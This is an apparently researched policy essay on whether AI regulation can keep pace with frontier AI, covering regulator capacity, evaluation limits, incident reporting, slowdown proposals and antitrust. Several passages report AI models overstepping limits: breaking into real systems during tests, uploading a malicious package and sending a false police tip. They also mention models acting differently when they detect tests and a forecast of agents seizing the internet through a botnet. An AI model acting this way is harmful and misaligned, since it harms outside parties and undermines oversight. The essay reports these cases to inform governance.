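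That success required a legislature willing to write the pledge into law. The summits themselves became less ambitious. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris in February 2025, and the organisers of the Delhi summit a year later put more emphasis on AI's economic benefits. Both the United States and China supported the Delhi declaration, but it was voluntary and very general.

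The network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began with a statement in Seoul and first met in San Francisco six months later. Its members have tested models together in several languages, which helps to show whether a safeguard that works in English also works in Swahili or Korean. If members used the same tests, developers could avoid repeating them in each country. But Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings. Without that power, an institute that found a dangerous model would have to ask the developer or its own government to act.

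### Do developers move to avoid rules?

There is little sign that strict rules have driven frontier developers to countries with no AI law. Schwab and colleagues found that no developer based outside the United States and China had trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fell below it. OpenAI and Anthropic remained in San Francisco after California's law took effect. Developers need skilled researchers, investors and enormous data centres, and moving wouldn't exempt them from a law that applies to any product sold in a market, wherever its developer is based.

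Companies do engage in regulatory arbitrage, in the strict sense of moving parts of their work to avoid rules. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two large Chinese technology companies, were training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips that the United States would not let them import. This suggests that export controls, which depend on where the chips are, are easier to avoid than rules on sales, which depend on where the customers are.

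Foreign competition is another way around the rules, because a company in another country can offer what a regulated one is not allowed to. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most leading Chinese developers release their models' weights. If a safeguard is required only of American companies, people may therefore be able to download a model of similar general ability without it about seven months after the American model's release, and sometimes much sooner. The average may not hold for a specific danger, since a Chinese model might match an American one in hacking sooner than in other subjects.

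A seven-month lead is still useful. In that time, software companies could find and repair many of the weaknesses that a new model can exploit. A 30-day review would use up about a seventh of the lead if the developer could do nothing else in the meantime, so claims that short reviews would lose the lead are exaggerated. But a national rule can't keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for long. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

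Companies have also kept products out of strict jurisdictions, usually for a few months.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Likely legal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy regulators' questions |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU users | Uncertainty about EU rules, according to Meta |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | EU competition rules, according to Apple |
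| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | None stated |

None of these cases was a response to the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which began only in August 2025. Privacy and competition law had more to do with them. Some companies may also have used a delay to put pressure on regulators, or launched first where they had more customers. Bertuzzi suggests that the Act could delay the EU release of some of the most advanced models by a few weeks. That would hurt European users, but much less than losing the models altogether. If a model is dangerous, the delay might also give European officials time to learn from problems elsewhere.

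### Does coordination need a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Schwab et al., Chatham House, 2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. It gives three reasons: private companies hold the information about what their models can do, rivalry prevents governments from making binding promises, and international institutions can't enforce anything. A cross-border crisis could change the politics, but only if there were already institutions to build on.

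Much of the history supports this. Governments founded the Basel Committee within months of the Herstatt failure and agreed on the nuclear notification treaty five months after Chernobyl. The events of 2026, though modest, also fit. The United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel in the same summer that AI agents broke into outside systems.

A crisis does not always bring agreement. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and the World Health Organization already existed to coordinate a response. Its members began negotiating a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted the text in May 2025, by which time the United States had left the talks. The treaty is still not in force. An AI disaster could divide governments even more, especially if each suspected the other of causing it.

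Supporters of small agreements think governments can do useful work before then. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay call their proposals "no regret" steps. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can fill the gaps in their domestic laws without first agreeing on which AI abilities to prohibit. They also cite a forecast of "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared standards that companies in the market are expected to meet. The path from the Seoul commitments to California's law is a good example, but this convergence took place mainly among countries and companies that were already willing. It has not led the United States or China to accept a limit on its own developers.

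The evidence supports Chatham House's position on binding limits, but on nearly everything else it supports the institute's opponents. Only a serious shock seems likely to make the United States and China accept inspections or a cap on training. Smaller measures taken beforehand could still determine what governments can do after such a shock. After Chernobyl, the IAEA could build on guidelines and a board it already had. For AI, the equivalent would be an agreed definition of an incident, a list of officials to call at any hour, and a common way to test a suspect model. The two countries could settle the first two without a treaty and without slowing down their developers.

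## Do regulators have the staff, access and tests they need?

A shared test for suspect models is useful only if governments have staff to run it and access to the models. The main government testers outside China are a centre in the US Commerce Department, Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office. The table compares them with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an established safety regulator.

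| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | $11 million | Part of the 93 AI posts at its parent institute | Voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | No separate agency budget | About 40 in its AI safety unit | Legal right, enforceable since August 2026 |
| FDA, drugs only | About $2.1 billion | Several thousand | No new drug may go on sale without its approval |

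### The American centre

The US centre, originally the AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST puts the centre's existing budget at $11 million and asks Congress for another $16 million and 34 more posts. Congress was still working on the request in June (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, still put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

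NIST planned to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the extra money, and four without it. The best-paid technical posts in the request have a salary of $169,279, about a sixth of what Thomas estimates scarce AI experts cost. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's institute has attracted very good technical staff while paying less than the private sector.

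Leadership turnover has probably hurt the American centre as much as its budget has. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Supporters of closer White House ties expect the centre to get more attention and perhaps more money, but critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

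Outsiders can't easily check, because the centre now publishes less. In June, Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Associated Press later wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is slightly overstated, since NIST lists new guidance from the renamed centre on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities. But the recent model assessments on NIST's list mostly concern Chinese systems, so the public learns little about the American models that far more Americans use. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework,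 despite a September agreement that settled part of a lawsuit over them.

### Access by consent and access by law

The centre works through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. These can give testers very good access. NIST (2026) reported in May that developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none, which lets officials see what a model could do if someone got around its protections. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen the centre and have it measure how far AI is improving AI.

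Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on consent, because it cannot compel a company to share a model. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, and it has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but warn that its early access has been under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. A legal right of access would protect the institute if a developer stopped cooperating. It might also make developers less willing to share informally, and an American company could respond by releasing its models later in Britain.

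The European Commission has a right of access to models, including their source code, but that is of limited use without people who can interpret what they find. The Commission may appoint outside experts, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety.

The FDA has both legal powers and staff. Kornbluh puts its budget for work on drugs at $2.1 billion. Comparing the budgets directly would exaggerate the gap, since the FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year and also monitors thousands already on sale. Its legal powers may matter more than its budget. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, so withholding data delays its own approval. An AI developer that withholds data from the American or British testers can usually launch anyway, although the cases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 showed that Washington has other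 ways to apply pressure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration is regularly preventing releases, on unspecified criteria.

The FDA's timetable is too slow for AI regulators to copy. A standard drug review takes about ten months, and at the recent rate AI models' time horizons grow almost sevenfold in that time.

### Why the tests lag behind

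American proposals for a review before release usually allow thirty days. That is enough for METR to measure a model's time horizon, but looking for dangerous abilities can take longer. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4, and that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. It also reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with newer models.

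Thorough tests also cost more. Britain's institute warned in July that results on cyber risk depend on how much computing power the testers use, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a system on a small budget may succeed if it runs for longer or makes more attempts. A regulator that cannot pay for such tests may therefore understate the risk from a well-funded attacker.

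A good test of AI models soon becomes too easy. Researchers published GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in November 2023, when GPT-4 answered 39% correctly. Ten months later, OpenAI's o1 scored about 77% on a selected part of it, while experts with doctorates scored about 70%. After that, the test could no longer measure how far a model was above expert level on such questions. Anthropic cited this problem as an argument against rigid government standards in a blog post quoted by Axios (2025). But an agency with enough staff could replace its tests as they became too easy.

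Test questions can also leak into the data developers use to train their models, which makes scores too high. NIST's new platform, AI Technology Evaluation, will grade models on data that only it provides (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But someone has to keep producing that data, and each new set costs money.

Even a fresh test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model completes 6 of 20 hacking tasks, its success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%, assuming the tasks are a random sample. With 60 successes in 200 tasks, the interval narrows to between about 24% and 37%. Long, realistic tasks matter most, but they are expensive to build, so testers usually have few of them.

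Rare failures are harder still. If a model behaves well in all of n independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its failure rate is roughly

3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, so a million uses might produce up to 10,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use. Models may behave differently when they detect a test. If they do, more trials of the same kind would not remove the error. Regulators therefore also need evidence from actual use, including reports of what went wrong.

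### Two months to report a false tip

The companies' disclosures in 2026 show how late such evidence can arrive. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

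A smaller case better illustrates the problem of delay. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times in October. The police had the tip all along but no reason to suspect that an AI company's model had sent it. At the recent rate, time horizons grow by almost half in two months, so a regulator that waited for the report would have learned about a model well behind the newest ones.

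Faster detection depends mostly on the developer, which holds the logs of what its agents did. A regulator can require the company to keep and search those logs. The American centre's new guidance on incidents covers training and testing, where the summer's break-ins happened, but companies don't have to follow it.

### What companies must report

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Drug companies also have 15 days to report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours once it takes effect, and Illinois's new law includes a similar reporting duty.

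These deadlines would have done little to shorten the Philadelphia delay, because California's deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident. California also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A false tip would not qualify, and neither would most break-ins that hurt nobody. The state would therefore miss many of the minor incidents that could warn it of a serious one. The EU's code of practice is broader here, since it asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is hurt.

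SB 53 covers models that companies use only internally. Large developers must give the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Because the companies do these assessments themselves, the value of the summaries depends on how thoroughly each company has looked for risks.

Several federal proposals would go further. In September, senators proposed a measure to have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Kornbluh describes a House bill that would require developers to report safety incidents to the federal government. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

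In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies also be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, notes that this would give the federal government a closer look at how models are developed while Jay Clayton's task force works out the government's relationship with developers. The proposal addresses a gap, because a company can use a powerful model to build its successor for months before either reaches the public. The White House's private framework appears to limit a company's own use of a model while officials test it, according to Fortune (2026), but it is voluntary and applies only when a model is nearly ready for launch.

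Self-improvement by AI is hard to define. Lorica (2026), who is openly cautious about new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, or whether the agent would also have to run experiments and choose the best results. This is a strong objection to a ban, because a company needs to know what is illegal, but a weaker objection to a disclosure rule. A regulator could ask which experiments AI agents ran without human direction, how much computing power they used and who approved the results, without deciding where self-improvement begins.

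Interpreting the answers would take skilled people. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks at Anthropic alone, so covering five developers continuously at that level would take about a dozen analysts. But officials could receive confidential evidence that METR had to leave out of its published report.

### Could regulators use AI themselves?

Agencies have tried using AI in their work, with mixed results. In 2025 the British government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and reported that it found nearly the same themes as human analysts. The FDA introduced an assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to help staff read and summarise documents. Within weeks, employees told CNN that it sometimes invented studies, so they had to check its work. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the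 US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Some staff feared this would lead to mistakes in safety rules.

Drafting a rule and reading the comments on it are only part of rulemaking. If AI made a third of a one-year process ten times faster, the rulemaking would still take 8.4 months. Time horizons would grow about fivefold in that time, compared with tenfold over the full year. That is a worthwhile gain, but a language model can't visit workplaces to collect evidence, as OSHA's staff do, or shorten a public comment period set by law. Companies and campaigners can also use AI to write more comments for officials to answer.

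Careless use of AI could even delay new rules. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that American agencies must disclose how they use AI in rulemaking, because courts already expect them to explain the data and computer models behind a rule. An agency that hid AI's part in its reasoning would give opponents another ground for a lawsuit.

AI may help more with checking than with drafting. It can search agents' logs for suspicious actions, run routine tests overnight and compare a company's reports with its earlier ones. People still need to design the tests, as METR found when it asked models to do so. If a regulator relied on a developer's own model to examine that developer's records, a flaw in the model could affect both the conduct under review and the review itself. Using models from several developers and having staff check a sample by hand would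 reduce that risk, but would save less time.

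## Is faster regulation the right aim, or should AI development slow down?

More staff, better tests and standing powers would help governments catch up with AI. Some critics reject that goal. They argue that rules should stay slow, that few precise rules need to be written in advance, or that developers should slow down until oversight can keep up.

### The case for slow rules

Consultation catches mistakes that officials miss, such as the unworkable guarantee of accurate training data in China's draft rules of 2023. Hurried rules also tend to cover too much. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, testified against a package of AI bills before the New York City Council. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) warns that the bills' broad definitions could cover customer-service software, and that several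 bills would require companies to meet standards nobody had written yet. EU companies nearly had to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties before the standards for them were written. A bad rule, like a technology in Collingridge's dilemma, becomes harder to change once companies have organised themselves around it.

Compliance also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue pays 25%.

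Some critics think the leading developers want this result. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, attacks Amodei's plan to let the government block unsafe models. It compares such rules to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process that is too expensive for any generic drug to get through. *AI Regulation Is Unsafe* argues more broadly that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups in ways that harm everyone else. These critics worry about competition at home, whereas Mark Zuckerberg worried about falling behind China.

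In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replies that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. Limiting rules to those companies addresses the complaint about compliance costs. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and a shared speed limit makes it harder for others to overtake it. Karpf still considers an unregulated race the worst option, and he objects to letting the industry police itself.

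Waiting to regulate also has drawbacks. When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and others argued that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and Governor Newsom's veto called for an approach based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a high standard of proof can leave risks unregulated because nobody has had to study them. The first rules should therefore produce evidence. Without a federal law, officials improvised with export controls in June 2026 rather than deliberating carefully.

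This reply is convincing for simple duties such as incident reporting, which would do little damage if legislators got some details wrong. It is weaker for licensing, because a badly designed licence could keep useful models off the market for years.

### Resilience and existing law

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to prepare society for AI instead of closely controlling the technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the main defence against catastrophe. They argue that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligent AI would make things worse. They also expect the economy to change slowly, because companies need time to build products and reorganise their work around them. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that the transformative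 effects take place "over decades". If that is right, lawmakers can write rules about jobs at their normal speed.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that misuse does not have to wait for companies to reorganise. When AI is misused, the outcome depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. The paper's main example is software that automatically searches other programs for flaws. Such tools have been better than people at parts of this work for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them to repair their own systems.

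Kapoor and Narayanan recommend using AI to run mock attacks on hospitals, schools and power grids, paying people who report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic biological material more carefully. These precautions work whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none.

They would want stronger justification for any measure that restricts people before harm occurs, burdens companies for what their customers might do, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The directive that took Fable 5 offline arguably did all three. They cite encryption as one warning. The US government once tried to stop its spread with export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. They are less concerned about voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

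Existing liability law can also adapt without new legislation. People injured by a product can sue even if no statute mentions AI, and the general duty to take reasonable care applies to each new model. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) makes the related argument that remedies should be aimed at where a risk arises.

However, the threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, an expected loss to society of $5 billion. If its developer has only $50 billion to lose, the developer's own expected loss is $500 million, so it has a financial reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as the danger would justify. Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers are unlikely to bear the social costs of the harm they cause, so they underinvest in safety. Compulsory insurance could help,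 but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on.

Liability deals worst with irreversible harm, because a court cannot restore the lives lost in a pandemic. Resilience does better if hospitals and utilities strengthen their defences before an attack, but that takes public money and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little of this, and they blame the same veto points and procedures that slow regulation. Resilience therefore has a pacing problem too, and it may be even harder to solve because thousands of organisations have to act, whereas pre-release review involves a handful of developers.

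*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI is not continuous with earlier technologies just because its effects are gradual at first. But it accepts that the two authors' policy conclusions may be correct, because strong defences are more urgent if AI is abnormal.

### The developers' calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the Hugging Face breach, in which a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

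Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now, an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three parts:

- Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.
- Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
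- Governments try to bring in authoritarian states.

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported the idea, and Hassabis had already proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed, according to Parekh. TechRadar complained in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* (2026) that no company had said which model it would delay as a result.

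OpenAI had already paused some work in August, and both companies have since announced further delays.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
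| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November |
| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training |

OpenAI stopped work in September because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause lasted only 11 days, but it led to changes that an inspector could check. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

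*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training for six weeks because it wanted time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, not because of a security incident.

### Speed limits in law

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. Parekh reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The law would also block a model's training or deployment if safety had not improved along with capability.

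Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is much weaker. Its researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. At the recent rate, time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days, compared with 47% in 60 days and 77% in 90. Even the longer wait would only slow self-improvement.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. One of the bill's definitions of superintelligence, a system that exceeds human cognitive ability,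 would be hard to apply to models that outperform experts on some tasks and do badly on others. Amodei rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

AI development would have to slow down a great deal to match ordinary lawmaking. For a two-year rulemaking to span only two doublings of the time horizon, each doubling would have to take 12 months instead of 3.6, which is less than a third of the recent pace. A single pause would give officials extra time equal to its length, but it would not change the pace of progress afterward.

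### Rivals who do not join

In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that tens of thousands of people signed it but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic has said that pausing alone would only change which developer was in front. It wants any pause to include several leading developers in more than one country, with a way to check that each has stopped. The developers would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

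Outside evaluators working inside each company could do some of the checking. Amodei's model for this is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But access is not enough if warnings go unheeded, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. METR's visit to Anthropic showed how much a company may withhold from the public.

China is the larger obstacle. Parekh cites Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it. He wants to keep the lead, so his plan requires either that China take part or that export controls slow Chinese developers by a similar amount.

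### Would an agreement be legal?

American competition law could prevent even the domestic part of the plan. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category.

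A company may lawfully pause on its own because it makes no agreement with competitors. The terms that would make a joint pause credible, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an agreement exists. Felstead thinks companies could more easily defend separate contracts with a shared auditor, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Courts may also reject safety as a defence, as the Supreme Court did in 1978 when an engineering society argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

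On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, seeking an injunction and three times their losses. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their evidence consists of public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, but do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that they cooperated on safety.

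Officials have shown little sympathy for the companies. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that they were sincere in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". An exemption has had some support in Congress, where senators tried to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

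Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an antitrust exemption but see value in guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. One expert points to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another fears that technology would make a statutory exemption obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. But federal guidance would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

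Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that stop to comply with a law are not conspiring. One of the Chamber's experts also prefers regulation to an exemption. A binding slowdown would then depend on Congress, which is slow to act and which the slowdown was meant to give more time. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, an American waiver would also not settle the matter in Europe, where companies have nobody to ask for one.

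### The facts in dispute

The choice between these approaches depends partly on how quickly AI spreads through the economy. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their later essay, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. This supports patience with labour rules, but Kapoor and Narayanan agree that we can infer little from it about cyberattacks.

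People also disagree about how reversible the harms will be. If most resemble the false police tip in Philadelphia, courts and later rules can deal with them. A global botnet would be much harder to undo, and nobody could recall a pathogen once it had spread. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face breach hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. He treats it as a warning of what more capable agents could do, but a sceptic could cite the same facts as evidence that society can absorb such incidents. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe that would settle the argument, so people's positions depend largely on how far they trust forecasts.

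The third dispute is about how far rivals trail. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available abilities at a few months at most, which would make restrictions a poor substitute for resilience. Amodei estimates that China is 6 to 12 months behind, which would leave more room for delay. Kaplan's figures on Claude suggest that rivals may need less computing power to catch up than outsiders had assumed, so the gap could also shrink. Governments could measure the gap separately for hacking, biology and other dangerous abilities by giving the leading models and the best downloadable ones the same tests. They would then have a better idea of how many months they could gain from a delay.
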